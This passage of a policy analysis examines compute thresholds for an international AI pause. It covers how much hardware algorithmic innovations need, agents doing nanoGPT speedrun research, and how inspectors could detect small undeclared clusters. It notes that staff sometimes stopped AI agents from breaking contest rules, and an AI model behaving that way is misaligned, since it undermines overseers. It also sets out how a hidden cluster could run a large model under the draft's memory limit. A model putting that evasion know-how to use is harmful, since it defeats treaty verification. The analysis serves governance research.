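| 16 H100s | MIRI's draft | 15 |
| 101 H100s | *A Narrow Path* | 20 |
| 1,010 H100s | *Keep the Future Human* | 23 |

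The median is about 2.6 H100s. Even a threshold of one H100 would have missed a quarter of the innovations, including the Transformer.

The innovations that a low threshold would have caught are also not the most worrying ones. Eight used more than 16 H100-equivalents, and seven of those are methods for spreading training over many chips. Their inventors needed many chips to test them, but somebody hiding a small cluster has little use for such methods. Of the 14 innovations outside that category with a known hardware speed, only one used more than 16 H100-equivalents. With a limit set there, monitors would have seen much of the research on very large clusters but almost none of the methods that make a small cluster more useful.

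The 13 innovations without a hardware figure could change this share. Many are recent, and several took around 10^23 FLOP, so their developers probably used more than sixteen chips. If all 13 exceeded the limit, it would have caught 21 of the 36 innovations instead of about a third. However, a group could have done most of this work more slowly on less hardware. Sixteen H100s can perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year in 16-bit arithmetic, which is enough for all but one of the 27 innovations with a known total. In 8-bit arithmetic, they can perform enough for all 27. None of the 27 reached 10^24 FLOP, so MIRI's training ban would not have prevented any of them.

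### Limits of the count and the trend towards larger experiments

Published papers describe the experiments that worked, and researchers may have used much more compute on failed ones. Barnett therefore treats the totals as a lower bound on what researchers used. The work itself may have required less, because researchers with less hardware would have been more careful with it. The totals also leave out the earlier research a method builds on and much of the later work needed to confirm it on larger models.

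The list leaves out the many methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep secret, which may need more computing than the published ones. It also leaves out post-training, where researchers have since made much of their progress, including in models that reason at length before answering. Barnett thought that post-training experiments might need less computing than pretraining ones, but warned that this could change as companies spent more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

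The strongest evidence for a higher threshold is that the computation used in research has grown over time. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of computation, total computation rose by a factor of 2.53 each year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38) and hardware speed by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, because performance per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.3 each year.

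If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. Dividing the number of chips by 2.14 for each earlier year gives a median of about 100 H100s in 2025. If that estimate is right, a sixteen-chip threshold would now catch most new pretraining methods, though it would have missed most older ones.

But the trend reflects what researchers chose to use while computing was plentiful. A company with thousands of idle chips has little reason to limit a test to two. Barnett expects researchers under a strict cap to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small systems. A threshold based on the projection for 2028 would therefore be safe only if large experiments had become necessary, which the trend alone cannot establish.

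### Whether small experiments hold at large scale

Large experiments might be necessary, in part because a method that works on a small model can disappoint on a large one, and the reverse. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with between 1.6 and 29 million weights, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes saved less than half the computation. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an older design called an LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

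The researchers then compared Transformers with LSTMs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8 times to 29 times as they demanded better performance. They extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the computation typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that all the improvements together made training 3,360 times more efficient than in 2012. At very small scales, the gain was less than 100 times. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

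Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers might not recognize an important method until they try it on a large model. Barnett finds that many innovations need little hardware, but gives every innovation the same weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues weigh innovations by their effect and find that very few matter much. A threshold could therefore miss most innovations and still be useful if it caught those few.

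The history of the two big changes gives mixed support for that hope. Barnett's figures show that the Transformer, by far the more important of the two, came from a machine slower than one H100, and its advantage was already clear at that scale. Finding the better balance between model size and data took much more compute. Earlier researchers had got the balance wrong partly because their models were too small, and the 2022 study that corrected them, known as Chinchilla, took about 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need five months for that in 16-bit arithmetic, so an undeclared cluster could run even this study.

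The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. The evidence that small experiments can mislead comes from small experiments itself, and the team extrapolated their results over several orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) instead fitted statistical models to data from existing language models and found that changes in how performance scales had contributed very little to algorithmic progress. That analysis could have missed an effect that a direct experiment reveals, because older methods and smaller models tend to occur together in the historical data. Since both approaches are credible but disagree, a government should not base a treaty on either alone.

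*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of the results by Gundlach and colleagues. Methods may have favoured large models because companies were expanding their clusters and looked for methods suited to that scale. If so, a limit on computing would redirect research towards small models, as Barnett also expects.

The argument about scale may matter less than it appears for a threshold of sixteen chips. Sixteen H100s are a small cluster today, but in 19 days they can complete a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues found the large gains. The owner of a hidden cluster also only needs a method that works on a model the cluster can train, and the owner can test that directly. Scale dependence would mostly hinder someone who develops methods in secret for later use on a much larger cluster.

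### Methods from one server, and from AI agents

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a language model with 124 million weights as efficiently as possible. The original track uses a single server with eight H100s, exactly the limit in the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In 2024 the contest produced Muon, an optimizer (the rule for how each training step changes the weights). The Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. Muon is a clear example of a method that began on one server and still worked on a model thousands of times larger.

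AI agents now do this kind of research too. Prime Intellect, a company that builds AI training tools, let two commercial coding agents work for two weeks on the contest's optimizer track, where the goal was to reach a fixed accuracy in as few training steps as possible (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200 chip-hours. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. Sixteen H200 chips would take about 36 days to run the same experiments.

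The agents did a great deal of useful work in this experiment, but they still depended on human ideas and some supervision. They mostly combined and adjusted published methods, and when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, they could not improve on the baseline. The staff also stepped in about 100 times, usually to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules.

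A later and more controlled test, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 18 models in 153 runs. Each agent had eight H200s and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than a week. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 closed 52.2%.

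None of these runs produced a fundamentally new method either. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models produced similar ideas, but the better ones repeated doubtful experiments, measured random noise and went back to ideas that had failed earlier. Eight chips were enough for this ordinary, careful laboratory work. The company doesn't claim that the resulting methods would help to train large models. Some methods from the contest, such as Muon, do help, but nobody has shown that these would.

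Leading companies test their models' research skills on even less hardware. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI used a single H100 for less than a day in one such evaluation, and Anthropic's version runs on a machine with ordinary processors. A company can therefore learn something about an agent's research skills on a machine too small to meet any cluster threshold. Because these evaluations are tests and don't aim at new discoveries, they don't show that useful research is possible at that size.

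### Running a large model on undeclared chips

In Prime Intellect's controlled test, the eight chips trained only the small experimental models. The agents ran on their developers' servers, and the experimenters reached them over the internet. A cluster threshold does not cover this arrangement, because the undeclared site needs only enough chips for its experiments. Monitors at the data centre that runs the agents might notice the research, or the agents' developer might refuse the requests. A group that wants to avoid both risks has to run an agent on its own hardware.

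MIRI's memory limit leaves room for that. A model's weights need

10^12 weights × 1 byte per weight = 10^12 bytes, or 1,000 GB

if the model has a trillion weights and the owner stores each in 8 bits, which is one byte. The draft agreement lets an undeclared cluster have up to 1,280 GB, so the model fits with 280 GB to spare for the text it is working on. Kimi K2, whose weights Moonshot published in 2025, is a real example of about this size. Its owner would not even need sixteen chips. Four of NVIDIA's B300 chips have between 1,050 and 1,150 GB, depending on which of the company's figures is right, and count as only about nine H100-equivalents.

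Stored at 4 bits per weight, the same model needs 500 GB and would fit on seven H100s, though the lower precision may make it somewhat less capable. A smaller model like gpt-oss-120B, with 120 billion weights, needs about 60 GB at 4 bits and fits on a single H100, which has 80 GB. A memory limit that excluded every useful open model would therefore have to be lower than the memory of one H100.

An undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s could repeat Prime Intellect's whole project in about seven weeks. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token, the word fragment that a language model reads or writes. A common rule of thumb is two operations per weight used, which gives 64 billion FLOP per token. If the sixteen H100s run at a tenth of their top speed, as they might when generating text, they can process about 25,000 tokens a second. Prime Intellect counted 23.9 billion tokens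 in its two-week experiment, most of them probably text that the agents had read before. Processing that many would take 11 days, in addition to the 36 days of experiments.

This estimate is rough and perhaps generous, because the original experiment used stronger models than Kimi K2. But even if the project took ten times as long as estimated, it would take only about a year. A sixteen-chip limit does not prevent a small group from running its own automated research, but it does limit how many experiments the agents can run, since each chip that runs an agent is unavailable for training.

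### How much AI already speeds up research

The best evidence on how useful AI is to researchers comes from a company with far more than sixteen chips. Between August and October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops Claude. METR staff examined internal performance data, training records and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from growing over the next year.

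The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included, as Lorica notes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall confidence interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removal and quotes the company's reason, which was to avoid helping other developers move faster.

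In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain for individual researchers. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so the improvement of methods must have sped up by a factor of two to three. Better methods in turn require both research labour and chips to test ideas. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the gain in labour must be roughly the square of the gain in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for new ideas getting harder to find and arrives at about ten times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

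The more important question for a threshold is how much a shortage of chips holds research back. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips, and that these extra chips account for much of the acceleration. By this account, AI itself contributes less than half of it. Tadepalli sees this as a reason to regulate the computing power companies use for research, not only their largest training runs.

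The formula also shows roughly how much a hidden project would slow down. Suppose a team with 1,600 H100s has to continue with 16. Its computing falls to a hundredth, and 0.01^0.45 is about 0.13, so it works about eight times more slowly. To regain its original speed, it would need about 43 times as much labour. AI agents would not easily supply that labour, because they need chips too, and the team has only 16 for everything.

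This is the best argument that a low threshold slows secret research even if it can't reveal it. But the argument depends on a formula meant for large companies that may not hold for such a small cluster. An eightfold delay would also be much less reassuring if the starting point were Anthropic's current speed, or if someone stole a large company's methods and needed no experiments to find them. The same formula implies that the 1,010-H100 threshold in *Keep the Future Human* would let a hidden project work six or seven times as fast as one with 16 H100s, given the same labour.

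### How fast the threshold would have to fall

Research done anywhere can weaken a threshold if its results spread. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as both MIRI and Barnett assume, MIRI's limit would have to be 16 / 3^t H100s after t years to protect equally well. It reaches one H100 when 3^t = 16:

t = ln 16 / ln 3 = 2.77 / 1.10 = 2.5 years

After another year the limit would be a third of an H100, which is about the speed of some top gaming cards.

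The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates it at 2.83-fold a year, rounded here to threefold. Gundlach and colleagues get about 2.1-fold a year from the changes they could account for. For very small models, they find a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of improvement everywhere, each year would bring two years of progress, and a threefold yearly decline would become ninefold.

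| Yearly fall in computation needed | From 8 H100s to one | From 16 | From 101 | From 1,010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.1 years | 6.8 years | 11.4 years | 17.1 years |
| 2.1 times | 2.8 years | 3.7 years | 6.2 years | 9.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 9 times | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |

The slowest rate is too optimistic for a cluster of sixteen H100s, because it applies to models far smaller than such a cluster can train. The ninefold rate is probably too pessimistic for a hidden project, since METR measured the acceleration at one company that keeps its methods secret. A rate between twofold and threefold seems most reasonable for planning, although no published estimate includes everything. The work by Gundlach and colleagues stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which an estimate they cite equates to about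 a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. At the threefold rate, another jump of that size would shorten the threshold's protection by more than two years.

Barnett's trend has the hardware that researchers use to find new methods roughly doubling each year, while the computation needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of three. In the 2.5 years that it takes the limit to fall from sixteen H100s to one, the median research cluster would grow almost sevenfold. Both trends can hold because repeating a result takes much less computation than discovering it. A large company may need 1,000 chips to find a better method, but once it publishes the method, somebody with sixteen can use it.

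The two trends therefore call for different policies. If new methods need larger and larger clusters, a fixed threshold will catch more of the research each year, and stopping that research will also slow the decline that weakens the threshold, so the limit could stay at sixteen for a long time. If researchers use large clusters only because they have them, they will move to small ones once monitoring begins, and the limit will have to keep falling. Barnett's table and the work on nanoGPT make the second outcome more likely for many methods, though perhaps not for the few that matter most. That supports MIRI's decision to combine its limit with a research ban.

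## How small a cluster inspectors could find

A low threshold is only useful if inspectors can find the clusters whose owners ignore it. How small a cluster they can find depends mostly on their access. With only satellite images from outside a country, they can probably find clusters down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents. A government that can read its own country's sales and electricity records might find clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, the threshold in MIRI's draft, though no government has tried.

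### What a satellite can see

Koopmanschap and Barten base the figure of 10,000 H100s on cooling equipment. At about one kilowatt each, these chips give off around 10 megawatts of heat. Such a site normally has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building can be fairly small, at about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers next to a small building stands out.

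A cluster of 1,000 H100s usually uses air-cooled chillers, as do hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 usually uses the kind of packaged air conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have, and a satellite image shows nothing unusual. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but only of the same exteriors, and they need access to the country's airspace.

The main test of this reasoning is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The real limit could therefore be several thousand chips lower. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number is based on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

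The figure also assumes that nobody is concealing the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They do not cover consumer GPUs or examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also leave out the legal, commercial and political obstacles to inspection, which they think could matter sooner than the technical ones.

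A cluster just under 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 50% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. Satellites alone could therefore help to enforce a ban at 10^27 FLOP, like the one in *A Narrow Path*. They could not do the same for MIRI's ban at 10^24, because such a cluster would pass that limit in about two and a half days. In a summary of their paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable if the training runs it forbids need more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Enforcing a lower limit would require other methods.

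### What electricity records can show

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that power data would help much in finding small sites. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters and chip factories have similar loads. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the load of 100 H100s. They argue that a 0.1-megawatt cluster is hard to distinguish from ordinary businesses that run day and night, of which the United States has millions.

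Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is much more optimistic. Sixteen H100s with their servers and cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as about twenty American households. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. The number that use 100 kilowatts must be smaller, so the estimate of "millions" looks considerably too high.

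A training cluster's electricity demand is also unusually steady. Parshall measures this by load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. It is about 0.5 for a typical business, which closes at night, and close to 1 for chips that train around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9. If the same share applied to all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,100 to visit. This estimate is rough because the sample was not representative and left out buildings between 25 and 50 kilowatts.

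Utilities already use electricity data in a similar way. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. A sixteen-chip cluster uses about seven times as much. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from its power lines and its customers' meters to find illegal cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each of those sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts. Sacramento's case is the closer precedent, because BC Hydro was looking for stolen electricity.

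These results apply most clearly to a cluster with its own electricity meter. Where power data are inconclusive, Parshall would add physical inspections. Many of the scenarios require a number comparable to the roughly 30,000 inspections that OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out each year. That is plausible for a national authority but far more than anything in arms control. New START, for example, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year.

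Parshall's work is also still mostly calculation. The most precise measurements come from meters on the Caltech campus, and Parshall found no public data from the instruments that utilities use where their lines leave a substation. More importantly, the method depends on a utility's cooperation. An American agency could probably get an American utility's records, but if the United States suspected the Chinese government of running a secret cluster, it would have to trust records supplied by China.

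### MIRI's ratings of eleven methods

In an appendix to MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways of bringing chips under monitoring at six cluster sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to one. One of the two tables covers a government's search of its own territory, and the other covers other countries' checks on that search. For each size, the researchers rate a method as very useful or as somewhat useful but not reliable, or they leave the entry blank. The ratings are their judgements, and they did not measure how often any method finds a cluster.

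The table below combines the two. "16 and up" means all the sizes they rated from 16 to 100,000.

| Method | Domestic: very useful | Domestic: somewhat useful | International: very useful | International: somewhat useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | 16 and up | – | 16 and up | – |
| Supply chain tracking | 1,000 and up | 16 and 100 | 16 and up | – |
| Inspections | 100 and up | 16 | 100 and up | 16 |
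| Storage and compensation | 16 and 100 | 1,000 | – | 16 and up |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 and up | 1,000 | 10,000 and up | 1,000 |
| Power monitoring | – | 10,000 and up | 10,000 and up | – |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 100 and up | 16 | – | 16 and up |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | 16 and 100 | – | 16 and 100 |
| Sting operations | 16 and 100 | – | – | – |
| Black market monitoring | 16 and 100 | 1,000 | 16 to 10,000 | – |
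| Whistleblowers | – | 16 and up | 16 and up | – |

No method has a rating for a single chip, because the drafters do not intend to register those.

MIRI agrees almost exactly with Koopmanschap and Barten about satellites. For clusters of sixteen chips, the methods MIRI rates as very useful all depend on paperwork, money or people: reporting, sales records, payments to owners who hand over their chips, undercover operations, informants on the black market and whistleblowers. MIRI gives mandatory reporting its top rating at every size down to sixteen chips, but reporting alone reveals only the owners who comply.

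The tables by Scher and colleagues combine how well a method works with how much it adds for a given user, so they are not a list of detection limits, and a blank does not always mean that a method fails. They rate power monitoring higher for foreign inspectors than for domestic authorities, even though domestic authorities have better data. This is probably because domestic authorities need it less, since they can demand sales records and enter buildings. Sting operations have no international rating because they would raise sovereignty problems. Parshall's results suggest that the domestic entry for power, which stops at 10,000, is too pessimistic.

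The appendix also has a timetable for registering clusters. The last column below shows how long a cluster of each size would take to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for MIRI's training ban, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Registered by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | day 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 12 days |
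| 100 | day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | year 2 | 2 years |
| 1 | never | 32 years |

Each deadline, for clusters from 10,000 chips down to 16, falls close to when a cluster of that size could complete a forbidden run. The deadlines seem to be based on how soon the authorities need to find the clusters, with little evidence about how soon they could. The Day 1 deadline is realistic only because governments are supposed to have located the clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement begins.

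On the first day, officials go to the largest data centres to make sure that no chips leave. By day 10, they have gone through server makers' sales records, interviewed people who build and maintain data centres, and begun checking sites with unusual power use. By day 100, they have moved on to start-ups and research organizations, and every owner of a covered cluster should have reported it. The search for unreported clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents continues until the end of the second year, long past the 120-day deadline in the draft's main text. A country could therefore make an honest effort, miss some small clusters and be in breach for well over a year.

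### Sales records, insiders and inspections

Sales records are the most promising way to find small clusters, because chip sales leave the same kinds of records whether the buyer orders one chip or a thousand. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chipmakers, distributors and server companies, and letting international inspectors check samples. If the declared clusters contained fewer chips in total than manufacturers had sold, investigators could use the records to identify buyers to question.

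The available records have large gaps. The research group Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it had identified held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the remaining 4.5 million chips. If each of those million chips were as fast as an H100, they could form 62,500 clusters of sixteen. MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought 100,000 to one million H100s into China, where American inspectors would most want complete records.

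New chips are easier to follow because very few companies make them, so Koopmanschap and Barten see no cluster size at which tracking from the factory stops working. If tracking began on the first day and covered every new chip, inspectors would have to search only once, for chips sold earlier. This is a strong reason to start tracking well before governments agree on a threshold.

Whistleblowers and interviews become less useful as projects get smaller, because fewer people know about them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each insider independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 94% with 287 insiders but only 5% with five. The 1% is invented, but the contrast makes it hard to accept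 MIRI's equal rating of whistleblowers for clusters of 100,000 chips and clusters of sixteen. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people a project needs.

Rewards could raise the chance that each person comes forward. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts whistleblowers first among the ways to uncover covert projects. He suggests as a model the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Yet he calls a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters, and a cluster of sixteen has only one more server. He says he did not analyse the question in detail, and he was writing several months before Parshall.

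Inspections can confirm a suspicion but are a poor way to search for clusters. Anyone who walks into a large data centre can tell what it is, but Scher and colleagues rate inspections as unreliable for clusters of sixteen chips. Their draft provides for challenge inspections, which one country can demand at short notice at a suspected site in another. These are modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives countries no right to refuse them. According to Scher, no member of that convention has ever demanded one. If governments are reluctant to demand inspections over chemical weapons, they may well be reluctant to do so over two servers in an office.

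### The smallest facility in other verification reports

General reports on verifying AI agreements mostly do not name a cluster size as low as sixteen chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* but give no minimum cluster size for any of them. They consider infrared images particularly promising because chips produce so much heat, but expect that rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations. They propose combining methods so that one covers another's weaknesses. This helps less at sixteen chips, where satellite and infrared images contribute almost nothing.

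In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask whether monitoring should begin at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, and conclude that nobody can yet say. The answer depends on whether the danger comes from training models or from running them, how fast methods improve, and how well developers learn to train one model across several sites. If all of these turned out favourably, monitoring the world's fifty largest data centres might be enough, but they think inspectors will probably have to cover much more. A year later, Scher and his co-authors at MIRI chose a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

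Scher and Thiergart do not expect electricity data to help much in finding even a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Parshall's claim about sixteen chips assumes that the authorities can monitor the national grid, whereas Scher and Thiergart have in mind a government that is hiding its own facilities, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of buildings, partly because more than 80% of the power data centres used at the time was unrelated to AI. In a later summary of their report, MIRI adds that monitoring only large data centres would give cheaters a reason to use smaller ones.

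In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that training across many sites will lose little efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones, though they do not say how small. They expect satellites and intelligence work to reveal only the broad shape of another country's computing and power infrastructure, so anything more detailed needs that country's cooperation. They judge that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort.

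Baker and colleagues, writing the same month, choose a much higher minimum. They cover only clusters with the power of thousands of leading chips, used for several months, and suggest that a minimum of hundreds of thousands might be more practical. A lower minimum would mean intruding on smaller clusters and even consumer hardware, and would require more precise methods, since a small violation can fall within the margin of error when inspectors check random samples. They would track chips from the factory onwards but might exempt people who own only a few. They treat satellite images and searches for undeclared sites as supplements to stronger methods, such as devices attached to the chips.

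They concede that a leading model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale. Their minimum is based on what inspectors can verify without too much intrusion, while MIRI's is based on how much computing might be dangerous. If both are right, some clusters are large enough to be dangerous but too small for inspectors to check reliably.

### A factor of 625

Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times MIRI's limit of sixteen. The gap will probably widen as chips become more efficient, because satellites detect cooling equipment, which depends on power use, while MIRI's limit is based on computing speed. According to Parshall, NVIDIA's eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, compared with 10.2 for the H100 version, but is more than twice as fast. A building with enough cooling for 10,000 H100s could therefore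 hold B200s equivalent to about 16,000 H100s, or about 1,000 times MIRI's limit.

One view of the gap is that a law can be useful even where outsiders cannot detect violations, because most owners would obey it and leave investigators with fewer sites to search. A duty to declare also makes prosecution easier, since an authority that finds forty undeclared chips need not prove what the owner did with them. Scher expects that criminal penalties would cut work on forbidden AI research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. Fear of punishment would presumably reduce undeclared hardware somewhat too.

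The opposing view is that a limit nobody can check creates suspicion. An American president could not be sure that China had declared all its clusters of sixteen, and China could not prove that it had. Scher and colleagues warn that without mutual confidence, the framework could collapse because each side suspects the other of developing AI in secret. Their draft makes such suspicion more dangerous by permitting sabotage and even military strikes, as a last resort, where there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. With a very low limit, inspectors would also keep finding trivial violations, such as a forgotten server in a laboratory, and governments would have to decide each time whether the other side had made a mistake or was cheating.

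The first argument is stronger for private owners and the second for governments. A national authority can use sales records, electricity data and search warrants to investigate a company, and by Parshall's figures it has a reasonable chance of finding even a small cluster. A government that hides its own chips controls most of those sources, so other countries have to rely on satellites, spies and defectors.

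An agreement could allow for the difficulty of finding small clusters by using two thresholds. Each country would have to pass and enforce a law requiring owners to declare clusters above sixteen H100-equivalents, but other countries would treat a hidden cluster as evidence that the government itself was cheating only if it were much larger, perhaps in the thousands. A few missed servers would then be a matter for the national police. But a government could run many small clusters and blame private owners if they were found, so other countries would still need to see the sales records and count missing chips.

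## What a low threshold would cost in intrusion

Searches for missing chips target cheats, but a low threshold also burdens honest owners. The size of that burden depends on the duties attached to the threshold, and MIRI's draft agreement requires far more than paperwork. For example, a university laboratory with three H100 servers would probably have to move them elsewhere.

### The duties in Article V

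Article V binds countries, so each country would need a national law to pass the duties on to owners. Scher and colleagues list these:

| When | What the country must do |
|---|---|
| Within 120 days | Find all covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities, and submit a register of each chip's location, type, connections and, where available, serial number |
| Every 90 days | Update the register |
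| Before any chip moves | Give 14 days' notice, wait for the agreement's technical body to approve the move, and let inspectors watch it |
| While the chips are in use | Give inspectors physical access and let them monitor what the chips do |
| When a chip breaks | Count it as working until the technical body certifies its destruction, and prevent anyone from reselling its parts without permission |

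The transfer rule would burden even small owners. A laboratory returning a faulty server to the manufacturer would have to wait at least two weeks, because the emergency exception covers only safety and security. The rule also applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips", whether or not they belong to a covered cluster. Read literally, it would cover a researcher who sells a single H100 to a colleague, although according to the notes the drafters decided against tracking every sale.

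Under the draft, declared facilities should be easy to reach, for example within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. They should also keep AI chips apart from most other computers. Data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are if they can be made secure. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into shared facilities, and the draft doesn't give a general rule for those in between.

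Owners would still own their chips but would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this "overly onerous", since cloud customers already work that way. That seems right for a company that trains models on public text, but the burden is greater for a hospital that keeps patients' scans on its own network, or a laboratory whose chips control a microscope in the next room.

Once the chips are in a declared facility, Article VII requires continuous on-site checks of how their owners use them. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Operators may also have to declare what they run, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check the declaration. If the technical body can't verify what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off. This monitoring would be very expensive in thousands of separate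 offices, which is why the drafters want small clusters moved into declared facilities.

### How many owners each threshold would cover

No public count of small clusters appears to exist. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compiles a list of about 500 systems, which it estimates covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes only systems that had at least 1% of the speed of the leading one at the time. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip cluster, so a new system needed about 2,000 H100s to qualify. The list is therefore useful for the 100,000-chip threshold but can't show how many owners lower thresholds would add.

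At 100,000 H100-equivalents, the rule would cover a few very large companies. The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds, which included one for training runs. The largest known public machine in early 2025, the American government's El Capitan, was 22% as fast as Colossus, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. No known university or government laboratory would have had to declare a machine.

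The lower thresholds require some guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of them, which leaves about 5.8 million for everyone else. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a "significant minority" of the total under "Other" and has no separate figures for universities, hospitals or start-ups.

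For their timetable, the MIRI drafters assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, with many small clusters and very few large ones. The same assumption gives a rough count:

number of clusters above size S = C × (1/S^α − 1/M^α)

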